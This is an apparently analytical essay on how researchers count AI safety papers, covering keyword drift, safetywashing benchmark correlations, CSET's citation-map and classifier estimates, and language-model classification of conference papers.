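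A search that uses only current terms finds a larger share of relevant papers as more researchers adopt those terms. Suppose researchers publish 100 relevant papers every year, and the phrase "AI alignment" appears in 10 of them in one year and 60 in a later one. The count rises sixfold with no increase in research. Over the same period, the count for "friendly AI" could fall toward zero with no decrease in research.

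Long keyword lists reduce this problem. The list that Roytburg used includes older terms such as "oracle AI" and "corrigibility" (a system's willingness to accept correction), newer ones such as "prompt injection" and "sandbagging" (deliberately performing badly on a test), and both "reward hacking" and "specification gaming". It omits "friendly AI" and "value learning", which probably matters little for a corpus that begins in 2020 but would matter to anyone who reused the list for papers from 2005. The papers in Roytburg's recall test also all date from 2020 or later, and the 91% recall figure combines all years, so it can't show whether recall changed over time.

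### Measured changes in vocabulary

Researchers have measured drift in other machine learning terms, and it can be abrupt. *Back to the Future* (2019) gives the example of "bert", which normally referred to a person in 2017 but often referred to a language model by 2018. A classifier trained on 2017 text to tell people from artefacts would make many mistakes on 2018 text, so drift affects trained classifiers as well as keyword lists. The study's method for making data from different years comparable did better than training on all the available data, according to the abstract in *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021). Adding more examples may not be enough to fix the problem.

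The largest recent change in vocabulary came with chat models. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading conferences. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model" through 2022, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Their share of all papers rose from under 4% in 2022 to about 19% in 2025, while the total grew from 8,733 to 19,800. A safety keyword list from 2021 would contain few of the terms that authors used in 2024.

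Small differences in wording also affect counts. In 2025, about 1,296 papers used the exact keyword "large language models", roughly a third of those with "language model" somewhere in their keywords. Some of the rest concern other kinds of language model, but many probably use a different form of the name. Khanbayov and Kurban merged variants such as "LLM" and "large language model" when they compared conferences. They also found that authors at ACL, a conference on language processing, tend to name the task, whereas authors at ICML tend to name the method.

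Such differences can make a count drift even if no author changes vocabulary. In Roytburg's study, a language model confirmed 90% of the keyword matches from ICML but only 35% of those from an archive of language-processing papers. Unless this gap comes only from how Roytburg processed the records, the keywords are less precise for language-processing papers, and their overall precision will fall as such papers make up more of the corpus. In Khanbayov and Kurban's corpus, the share of papers from ACL, a language-processing venue, rose from 15% in 2017 to 23% in 2025.

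The topics within safety research have changed too. Interpretability and related work fell from 56% of the papers that Silva classed as safety in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. A list of keywords that suited the 2020 papers would have missed more of the field each year. The early percentages are unstable because Silva found only 34 safety papers in 2020. The share for agent foundations, the most theoretical subfield, fell from 18% to 0.6%, although the number of papers rose from six to about eight.

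### Relabelling and "safetywashing"

When a label brings funding or prestige, researchers have a reason to apply it more widely. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title term for presenting work as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves a model's other abilities. The paper suggests three ways this happens: people assume that anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is safety research, companies want to look responsible, especially under public or regulatory pressure, and researchers describe their work in terms of safety to appeal to funders.

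Ren and colleagues didn't measure how often any of this occurs, but they tested whether benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) with a safety label measure anything different from general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the combination of scores along which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it to give each model a single capability score. They then correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on that benchmark.

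| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Alignment with human preferences | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to misuse | −31.4% |
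| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A company can report safety progress on these just by training a larger model. Both alignment benchmarks are in this group. This fits the history of the word "alignment", since people tend to prefer answers from a more capable assistant. Ren and colleagues also noticed that authors increasingly used "scalable oversight" for methods that improve a model's mathematics.

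The study classified benchmarks, not papers, and many safety papers use none of these benchmarks, so its results don't show that half of all safety papers are mislabelled. A property can also matter for safety even if it improves with capability. Ren and colleagues argue that such problems will probably shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should spend their time on others.

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, summarised the findings on the forum LessWrong, where readers questioned the method. One objection in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* was that newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, so the two could rise together without the benchmark measuring capability. The same reader pointed out that anyone could lower a correlation by including more models with extra safety training.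 In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and don't reveal a causal link, but defended them as a practical first step in finding out which problems will persist. Another reader argued that the spread of scores matters as well, because nobody can advertise progress on a benchmark where all models score about the same. adamk largely accepted this.

Later work supports the objection about the choice of models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. The correlation between how well models recognised harmless records and their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.85 for the first nine models and 0.16 for 20. With R-Judge's official score, F1, the correlation for the 20 models was 0.76. Whether the benchmark appears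 to test capability can therefore depend on both the models and the score used.

Safety benchmarks also agree poorly with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) studied 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to measure the same capability ranked models similarly, but those meant to measure the same aspect of safety, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often did not. Some of the safety benchmarks were even negatively correlated. The study notes that one safety concept may cover several distinct properties, so it doesn't treat the disagreement as proof of bad design. The disagreement does suggest that a shared safety label is weak evidence that two papers study the same thing.

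### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to measure precision separately for each year. A researcher reads a random sample of each year's hits, judges them all by one written definition, and corrects the count:

true papers = hits × precision ÷ recall

In the example where both rates fell, 533 × 0.3 ÷ 0.4 recovers the true count of 400. Estimating precision this way takes a lot of reading. Sampling 100 papers a year for 20 years means reading 2,000 abstracts, and when precision is around 50%, each year's estimate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Recall is harder to estimate because the independent list of relevant papers has to cover every year, and a list compiled recently will probably favour older papers whose vocabulary later caught on. Without a recall figure for each year, the correction accounts for words gaining new senses but not for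 the same kind of work getting new names.

Researchers can also vary their keywords by year, for example by searching for "friendly AI" in the 2000s and adding "jailbreak" when chat models arrive. This keeps recall more even, but researchers have to decide when to add each term, and each addition can produce a jump that looks like growth. Using every term for every year avoids these jumps but lowers precision in some years. A 2012 paper about jailbreaking, for example, is probably about phones. A sensible compromise is to publish the yearly counts with and without each important term, so that readers can see how much of the growth depends on it. Running a separate query for each subfield, as Juric and colleagues do, makes this easier.

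The most thorough remedy is to reclassify the whole series under one definition. Silva did this for 2020 to 2025, using the same language models and instructions for every year, and found that safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers. A rise that large is hard to explain by changes in vocabulary alone, because the models classified each paper by its main focus and not just its words. But they used titles and abstracts, which is where authors relabel their work. Silva's separate class for reliability removes some relabelled work but can't exclude a paper whose abstract presents a capability improvement as alignment.

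A fixed definition also reflects the period in which it was written. Silva's definition fits research from 2025 better than research from 2020, when fewer papers dealt with highly capable systems, so some of the thirteenfold rise in the share may come from the better fit. A researcher could check this by classifying the papers from every year twice, once under a definition based on the 2016 agenda and once under a current one. This would roughly double the work of classification and checking, and it would give readers two growth rates instead of one.

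## Citation maps and a trained classifier: the Georgetown counts

Researchers at Georgetown University's CSET have counted AI safety papers in two ways. In 2022, Toner and Acharya looked for them on a map of science that groups papers by their citations. In 2023, ETO, which publishes CSET's data tools, trained a classifier to label papers individually, and all of ETO's figures since then come from it.

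CSET looked beyond keywords for practical reasons. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) explains that a keyword query takes a long time to write and test, and can become outdated as vocabulary changes. Citation groups include papers that use other words, but their boundaries don't match topics neatly. CSET's two counts still depend on keywords, though less directly than a keyword search does.

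### Finding safety research on a map of citations

CSET's Map of Science divides the world's research papers into clusters, and at the time it used only citations to form them. Toner and Acharya searched the map in four steps:

1. They read three overviews of AI safety and chose three areas: robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its goal should be instead of having people specify it. They then listed 25 keywords, such as "adversarial example", "interpretab*" and "inverse reinforcement learning".
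2. They selected every cluster in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. There were 42.
3. They read the titles of 20 to 30 prominent recent papers in each cluster and dropped those on other subjects, such as spelling correction and electronic health records. This left 13.
4. They read titles and abstracts from a random sample of each remaining cluster to estimate how many papers were relevant. They dropped clusters below 40%, which left eight.

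| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, poisoned training data, hidden backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making neural networks easier to interpret | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
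| Reward learning | Robots that learn from people's demonstrations | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour or feedback | 1,352 | 81% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% |

The eight clusters contain 15,197 papers. Nearly 2,000 clusters on the map are mostly about AI, and these contain over 1.9 million papers. Dividing the first total by the second gives 0.8%, which is the source of the statement that safety may be less than 1% of AI research.

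That total includes every paper in the eight clusters, relevant or not. Multiplying each cluster's size by the share of its papers that were relevant gives about 12,700 papers, or 0.7%. The brief gives two different shares for the cluster on inferring goals, 81% in the main text and 56% in an appendix, but using the lower figure removes only about 340 papers. The 40% cut-off also makes little difference, because the five clusters that failed it contain only roughly 530 relevant papers out of 2,775.

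If the count is much too low, the missing papers are probably in clusters that never reached the shortlist. Toner and Acharya give the example of work on reward learning that uses deep reinforcement learning. The map might put such papers in a large cluster on deep reinforcement learning in general, where safety is a minor theme. They don't estimate how many safety papers are scattered this way, and describe the brief as an initial exploration.

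Clusters can include papers that a keyword search would miss. Some researchers call adversarial examples "evasion attacks", which wasn't among the 25 keywords. A paper that used only this phrase would still be in the right cluster if it cited the usual work on the subject. Since only one in 20 of a cluster's papers needed to contain a keyword, a few papers with keywords could bring in hundreds without them. Toner and Acharya also tried Chinese translations of their keywords and found no further clusters. They concluded that Chinese researchers either published on these subjects in English or cited enough English papers to end up in the same clusters.

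### Why adversarial examples dominate

The largest cluster, almost entirely about adversarial examples, holds 72% of the robustness papers and 29% of all the papers in the count. Much of its size reflects a real surge in research. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier label a school bus an ostrich. A follow-up paper in 2015 had more than 6,000 citations by the time of the brief. The robustness clusters contained almost no papers before 2014 and grew very quickly from about 2017.

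The method probably exaggerates the importance of adversarial examples. When almost everyone working on a problem cites the same two papers, a citation map will tend to put their work in one large and unusually pure cluster. The keywords also favoured adversarial examples. "Distributional shift" was not on the list because researchers use the term throughout machine learning, so work on that problem could be counted only if its cluster qualified for another reason. Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems. Their count is weak evidence for this, because the search was less able to find research on some of those problems.

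Of the three areas, Toner and Acharya found that robustness fit the idea of AI safety best. Reward learning fit worst, because many of its papers aimed to make robots more responsive to their users. They hesitated over learning from demonstrations, in which a robot copies what a person does, but included it. That work makes up most of the largest reward learning cluster, so someone using a stricter definition of AI safety could remove over a thousand papers from the total.

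The United States led in all three areas. China's output grew rapidly in robustness but was far behind in interpretability, where the European Union was a close second. Toner and Acharya suggest that European privacy law may have encouraged interpretability research, since people expected the law to create a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

Little of the count concerns the risks of very advanced AI, as one excluded cluster shows. The cluster had 1,268 papers on the future of AI, about 41% of them relevant to safety, and its most-cited works included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Toner and Acharya described it in an appendix but left it out of the total because fewer than half its papers were about AI. Including its roughly 520 relevant papers would barely change the share, but they could be the most important papers on the map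 for a reader interested mainly in catastrophic risk.

### Clusters that no longer exist

CSET must rebuild the map from time to time because new papers keep adding citation links between old ones. It did so in August 2021, so when the brief appeared in February 2022, its clusters no longer existed. Toner and Acharya therefore listed the closest match to each of their clusters on the new map.

In December 2025, ETO made a larger change and began clustering papers by the similarity of their titles and abstracts as well as by citations. According to ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science*, clusters based only on citations sometimes joined papers on quite different subjects because one cited another. The new map has nearly 92,000 clusters, which do not correspond one to one with the old ones.

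The clustering algorithm is partly random, so separate runs can put the same paper in different clusters. ETO reduces this problem by ignoring links that change the result from run to run and by setting aside papers with too few links until the clusters have formed. It also sets aside papers less than about 1,000 days old. If ETO applied that rule as written, only papers from before about March 2023 shaped the clusters in the December 2025 map. Most research on jailbreaking chat models is newer than that, so it would have been added to clusters formed from older work.

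ETO warns that clusters are a snapshot and can't be followed through time. If the 2022 count were repeated on today's map, the difference therefore couldn't be treated as growth. For yearly figures, CSET needed a method that classifies each paper individually.

### What ETO's definition includes

ETO's *Introducing Research Almanac* presented the dashboard and a new classifier for AI safety. CSET could train its classifier for AI in general on the subject categories that authors and editors assign to arXiv papers. arXiv has no such category for safety, so ETO had to write a definition and label its own examples.

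ETO uses the broad meaning of AI safety, which includes harmful side effects from any deployed system. A paper's main subject has to fit this definition. The guidelines list robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, reward specification, alignment with human values, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. They also include training for users and developers, and AI systems that coordinate well with people, so a paper on how warehouse robots work alongside human staff could count as AI safety.

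The guidelines ordinarily exclude most work on privacy, philosophical arguments about what fairness is, and the use of AI against existing dangers such as crime. Side effects must follow directly from what a system does, so a paper on how AI might eventually destabilise governments would not count. An argument that utilitarianism is the best ethical theory for AI probably wouldn't count, but a method for making systems follow utilitarian values probably would. Policy research is less likely to qualify, even when it is about AI safety. When a paper's subject is unclear, the annotators should assume it does not qualify.

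The definition is broad, but it excludes some work that almost everyone in the field would call AI safety. Research agendas ordinarily don't count, and papers that mainly frame a problem or pose questions for future work are less likely to be included. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would probably be excluded for both reasons. Much of the early writing on alignment was of this kind, so ETO's figures may understate that part of the field even though they include much ordinary work on reliability.

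### How ETO trained the classifier

ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and marked each as AI safety or not. The papers came from AI research in general and from conferences, workshops and online collections where safety papers were likely to appear. To get more training data without reading thousands more abstracts, the staff used weak supervision, in which people write simple rules and software uses them to label papers.

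ETO combined the 2,806 papers with 15,000 unlabelled AI papers, then used 15% of them to develop rules, 15% for validation (testing the finished model) and 70% for training. Of the 83 rules it wrote, 69 checked a paper's year or looked for words or patterns in its title, abstract or place of publication. The other 14 used groups of papers with similar vocabulary. Each rule counted for or against a paper, or gave no result. ETO kept only rules that were right at least 74% of the time on the development papers.

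The rules gave at least one vote to 99% of the development papers, and the average was about five votes per paper. The votes conflicted for about a tenth of the papers. The software combined the votes into an approximate label for each training paper, and ETO trained a logistic regression model on those labels. Such a model gives each feature of a text a weight, adds up the weights and turns the sum into a probability. It can therefore identify a safety paper that matches none of the 83 rules if the paper's wording is similar to that of papers that do.

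Most of the rules match keywords, so keyword drift can still affect the results. The safety classifier dates from 2023. ETO's log of major changes includes new data sources, new subjects and a new way of matching organisations, but no retraining of the classifier. If ETO has not retrained it, its recall has probably fallen as authors have adopted newer terms.

The rules that check a paper's year could have inflated measured growth. ETO doesn't describe them individually, but if one voted for safety when a paper was recent, the model could have learned to treat the vocabulary of recent papers as a sign of safety research. ETO could test this by retraining the model without those rules and comparing the yearly counts.

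### What the error rates show

On the validation papers, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%, which give an F1 of 76.3% for safety papers. ETO also reports a macro-averaged F1 of 82.5%. This is normally the plain mean of the F1 for safety papers and the F1 for all other papers, so the F1 for the others must have been 88.7%. Only one mix of papers fits all these figures. For every 1,000 validation papers, it is:

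| | Marked as safety | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled safety by staff | 246 | 62 | 308 |
| Labelled not safety by staff | 91 | 601 | 692 |
| Total | 337 | 663 | 1,000 |

About 31% of the validation papers were on safety, and the classifier wrongly marked about 13% of the rest as safety papers. It agreed with the staff labels on 85% of papers, compared with 75% for the second group of researchers in ETO's test of its definition. The model may have learned the staff's labelling habits, or the 256 papers in that test may have been harder to classify. If ETO spread its labelled papers evenly, only about 420 were in the validation set, so precision and recall each have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

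These error rates can't hold for AI research as a whole. If the classifier wrongly marked 13% of papers that are not about safety, it would mark at least 13% of all AI papers, even if hardly any were about safety. But ETO puts the share at about 2%. The false-positive rate was probably higher among the labelled papers because ETO chose many of them from places where safety work was common, so the ones that weren't about safety were often close to it. A typical AI paper, such as one on spotting crop disease in photographs, is much easier to reject.

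The classifier's precision on the full corpus is therefore unknown. If 2% of papers are marked and recall is 79.8%, the true share depends heavily on how many other papers are wrongly marked:

| Other papers wrongly marked | Precision | True share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 75% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 51% | 1.3% |
| 1.5% | 25% | 0.6% |

Every row is compatible with a reported share of 2%. Recall on the full corpus may also be below 79.8%, in which case the true share could be higher than in any row.

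CSET tested its classifiers for two newer subjects, large language model development and computer chip design, on random samples. Aiken and colleagues report precision of 88% for language models and 86% for chips. A random sample of the papers marked as safety would give a comparable figure for AI safety. Outsiders can draw one because ETO has published its labels for individual OpenAlex records since April 2024, with monthly updates. Each record's AI safety field is true, false, or empty if ETO's models did not class the work as AI.

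Someone who read 200 randomly chosen papers from those marked true could estimate precision to within about seven points. Repeating this for each year would show whether precision had changed over time. Recall is much harder to measure by sampling. If 0.5% of unmarked AI papers are on safety, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about five of them. It would be easier to take a list of safety papers that someone else has compiled and see how many ETO marked. Papers with an empty field should count as missed, because the safety classifier was never run on them. An audit like this would show what kind of papers the classifier marks, but it would not reproduce the Almanac's totals, which come from a larger corpus that merges several sources.

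### Three releases of the same series

ETO has published results from this classifier three times, each covering six years. *The state of global AI safety research* gave the first results in April 2024, and the 2025 and 2026 results each moved the period forward by a year. The 2026 total in the table is an estimate from ETO's country figures. The 11,829 papers with American authors are 21% of the total and the 6,772 with Chinese authors are 12%, so both imply a total of roughly 56,000.

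| | 2024 release | 2025 release | 2026 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
| AI safety papers | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | roughly 56,000 |
| With American authors | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| With Chinese authors | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| American share of the most-cited tenth | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Chinese share of the most-cited tenth | 20% | 18% | 16% |

The yearly number of papers grew by 315% from 2017 to 2022 and by 312% from 2018 to 2023. The totals suggest that ETO's records changed between releases, so the similarity of the two figures is less reassuring than it looks.

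If they had not changed, the totals would imply that there were fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023. The 2025 release drops 2017 and adds 2023, and its total is 15,000 higher. If output grew steadily over the years in the 2024 release, 2017 had about 2,000 papers, so 2023 must have had about 17,000. Growth of 312% since 2018 then gives about 4,000 papers for 2018. The 2026 release drops 2018 and adds 2024, and its total is about 11,000 higher, so 2024 must have had about 15,000. A fall is hard to believe, because *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that safety's share of papers at three large and growing conferences rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024.

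More likely, ETO added papers to earlier years between the releases, and its data for 2024 are still incomplete. ETO warns that the two most recent years may have material gaps because its sources take time to record new work. Each growth rate compares a fairly complete earlier year with a less complete later one, so the number of papers the classifier would mark has probably grown faster than reported.

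Safety papers' share of all AI papers has changed too. ETO's *The state of global AI research* counted about 1.2 million AI papers for 2017 to 2022, so 30,000 safety papers made up about 2.5%, which ETO reported as 2%. For 2019 to 2024, ETO attributes 459,932 AI papers, or 25%, to China, which implies a total of about 1.85 million. Safety papers would then make up about 3%. For the current share, this estimate is more suitable than the better-known 2%.

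### Why the American share fell by half

The American share of safety papers fell from 40% in the 2024 release to 21% in the 2026 release, even though four of the six years in the earlier release are also in the later one. Part of the change is real. In the 2026 release, the yearly number of safety papers with American authors grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, while the Chinese number grew by 365% and the Indian number by 1,481%. The American share of all AI papers also fell, from 18% in the 2024 release to 14% in the 2026 one.

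But changes in research can't explain all of the fall in the American share. The 2025 release had about 13,500 American papers (30% of 45,000), and the 2026 release had 11,829. American output was growing, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the count. If the 2025 release's count had grown at the rate shown in the 2026 release, there would have been about 15,000 American papers, or 27% of the total. On this rough estimate, changes in research explain only about three points of the nine-point fall between the two releases.

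The rest probably comes from how ETO links papers to countries. A paper whose authors have no known organisation counts toward the world total but not toward any country, so gaps in the records lower every country's share. Safety papers seem to have more of these gaps than other AI papers. In the 2026 release, the counts for the ten leading countries add up to 57% of all safety papers, compared with 69% of all AI papers. Both sums count international papers more than once, so the true coverage is lower. Safety papers may have more gaps because much safety work circulates as preprints, which often have poor data on authors' employers.

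In October 2025, ETO also updated the software that matches names such as "Google Research" to institutions, and it describes the result as more accurate. This changed its rankings considerably. In the 2025 release, Google was one of the three biggest producers of safety papers, and Tsinghua was the only institution in the top ten outside the United States. In the 2026 release, Carnegie Mellon is first, followed by Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and no company is in the top six. The two releases have five of their six years in common, so the institutions themselves can't have changed that much.

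The corpus's sources also changed. Aiken and colleagues listed Web of Science among them in December 2024, but ETO's current documentation doesn't. Web of Science has long recorded authors' addresses carefully, so losing it may have left more papers with no country assigned.

ETO's commentary understates these revisions. In the 2025 release, ETO wrote that American authors had dropped "a couple percentage points" relative to European ones among the most-cited papers. The published American share fell by 14 points, from 58% to 44%, while the European share rose by two points. ETO may have compared the new figures with a revised version of the old ones, but readers have only the published numbers.

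China's share may therefore have stayed at 12% because rapid growth in Chinese research offset a loss of author data. Comparing countries within one release is safer than comparing releases, though gaps in the data can still affect some countries more than others. Comparing each country's safety papers with its own AI papers also helps, because missing affiliations reduce both numbers. By this measure, safety was about 5.6% of American AI research and 1.2% of Chinese AI research in the 2024 release. In the 2026 release the figures are 4.5% and 1.5%, so the American share is still higher, but by a smaller margin.

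### How the 2% figure spread

ETO gave its 2024 results to one news outlet before publishing them. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) led with the 2% figure and added that safety made up 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 and 1% of Chinese ones. It noted that the count used a broad definition and that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, is a prominent supporter of AI safety. Such a funder might welcome a low figure as an argument for more safety research, but ETO's broad definition raises the figure.

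DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) dropped the qualifications and gave the figure as "less than 2%" in its summary, though ETO's own totals work out to about 2.5%.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) gave a similar figure, putting safety at an estimated 1–3% of AI publications. They used the estimate as evidence that society puts far more effort into making AI powerful than into making it safe, and asked companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. One of the 25 authors, Ashwin Acharya, had also co-written the 2022 brief. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

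The range is a fair summary of the two Georgetown counts and is wide enough to allow for some of their errors. It is less useful for judging how far budgets are from the proposed one-third share, because papers vary enormously in cost and companies publish only some of their safety research.

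## Language models that read every abstract

ETO's staff had to label 2,806 papers and write 83 rules before ETO could train its classifier. A large language model can sort papers from written instructions alone, so a small team can now classify every paper from several conferences. In each of three counts made with language models, AI safety papers make up about 3% of conference papers from 2020 to 2025, but the counts differ much more in which papers they include.

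### Writing the instructions

Researchers first define each class and write rules for borderline cases. A program sends these instructions to a language model with a paper's title and abstract, and the model returns one class, usually with a confidence level and a sentence or two of reasoning. The researchers then compare a sample of the labels with labels from a second model or a person.

The borderline rules matter as much as the definitions. Silva, who wrote *Whose Safety?* with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, used these:

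| Subject | Safety | Another class |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias in language models | Papers that treat it mainly as a safety problem of frontier models | All others (ethics) |
| Interpretability | General insight into how models represent things or reason | Explanations for the people a decision affects (ethics) |
| Privacy | Attacks that extract data from large language models | Training methods that protect privacy (ethics) |
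| Adversarial robustness | Language models and agents | Narrow vision models (reliability) |

Each rule can move many papers between categories. Silva and Oduro classified 949 privacy papers as ethics, and classifying them all as safety instead would have raised the safety count by 43%.

### Safety's share at three conferences

A count released in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash put each paper in one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It marked 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

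| Year | On safety | All accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

More than 90% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later, and the yearly number nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2024. Leaving out NeurIPS probably has little effect on the 2026 percentage, because the three conferences have similar shares of safety papers.

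In 2019 the model marked only 0.33% of all papers, so it can't have wrongly marked more than about that share of the papers on other subjects. At the same rate, at most about 40 of the 999 papers it marked from 2026 would be mistakes. The real number could well be higher, because many more papers in 2026 are about language models and mention harmful outputs or human preferences in passing, which makes them harder to reject than a 2019 paper on image recognition.

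The model also scored each safety paper on a seven-point scale for how centrally it addresses safety. The researchers wanted a score for relevance to existential risk too, but found that language models judged this poorly and that people sometimes disagreed with one another. The 8.3% therefore includes an unknown number of papers with only a loose connection to catastrophic risk.

### Who writes the papers

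In a second analysis, the same researchers searched each paper's first page and the start of its acknowledgments for the names of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an author's affiliation, a thank-you or a passing mention. Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text the researchers could retrieve, about 600 had a confirmed link to an organisation or funder on the list.

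In 2019, five of nine safety papers had such a link, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. Nine papers are too few to establish a trend, but the totals imply that about a third of the papers from 2019 to 2025 had a link, so the proportion seems to have fallen. The researchers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, far too few to explain the fall. A more serious problem is that lists of known organisations tend to leave out new ones, whose papers would then be counted as the work of outsiders.

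The ranking of organisations depends on how one assigns papers to them. When the researchers gave each paper only to the organisation that appeared to have led it, the top three were:

- MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, with 48 papers
- Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46
- Google DeepMind, with 42

Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. The researchers deliberately applied a looser test of leadership to organisations other than companies, which raised Mila's total. Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in 120 papers and the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most frequently acknowledged, in 10.

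The researchers conclude that people who want to help the field should try to improve the quality and relevance of its work instead of just adding papers. Their figures support the premise that most of the growth comes from outside the established safety organisations, but they didn't measure the quality of the papers.

### Ten conferences in two stages

Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025. About 77% came from four machine learning conferences, 21% from three on language processing and 2.5% from three on ethics and society. To save money, they used a short prompt to screen every paper and a 4,100-word prompt to examine the ones that passed. They estimate that this cost 81% less than using the long prompt on every paper.

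In the first stage, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash assigned each paper to safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. Its instructions were to choose safety or ethics when a case was unclear, because the second stage could remove papers but not restore them. This stage kept 3,172 safety papers and 5,202 ethics papers.

In the second stage, another version of the same model classified safety or ethics as a side note, a co-equal goal or the main goal of each paper. Removing the papers where it was a side note left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. The second stage could flag a paper as misclassified but couldn't move it, so a safety paper that the first stage put under ethics stayed there.

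The number of confirmed safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The share of ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% throughout.

Silva and Oduro checked the labels by giving the same prompts to Gemma 4, an open model from Google. Both models labelled 400 papers for the first stage and 454 for the second. Silva and Oduro weighted these samples so that the agreement figures represent the whole corpus.

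| Decision | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paper (as safety or ethics) or drop it | 98% | 0.89 |
| Which of the four classes it belongs to | 95% | 0.85 |
| Whether safety or ethics is at least a co-equal goal | 85% | 0.46 |
| Which group of subfields it belongs to | 85% | 0.83 |
| Whether the abstract mentions harm to people | 85% | 0.70 |

One author then read every paper on which the models disagreed about a label that mattered to the findings, and gave 131 labels. These matched the original labels 73% of the time. The author sided with the original model in 29 of 34 disagreements about whether safety or ethics was a real aim of the paper, and with Gemma in 18 of 30 disagreements about whether to keep a paper. In all 18, the first stage had kept a paper that the author would have dropped, which fits the instruction to keep unclear cases.

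The decision with a kappa of 0.46 greatly affects measured growth. Silva and Oduro report that the confirmed share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the screened share in every year, which they take as a sign that the trend is real. But a constant gap has a larger proportional effect when the share is small. The screened share must have risen about fourfold, from about 2% in 2020 to about 8% in 2025, while the confirmed share rose thirteenfold. Both series show safety's share rising by about six percentage points, which is the safer figure to quote.

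### Whose harms the papers count

Silva and Oduro made their count to test their argument that the prevailing definition of AI safety treats some harms as catastrophes but calls harms to Black people bias. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who holds that modern Western thought similarly treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he stood for all of humanity.

Silva and Oduro found that only three of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. This count doesn't depend on how the papers were classified. Their best evidence may be a handful of papers showing that tools for filtering toxic language, or for training models to behave better, can harm people who speak African American English. These papers examine side effects of safety measures but were framed and published as ethics.

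They also found that only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. This figure is weaker because their instructions excluded catastrophic risk and generic "harmful content" from the measure. A paper on stopping a model from helping to build a biological weapon wouldn't count unless it also mentioned some other harm to people.

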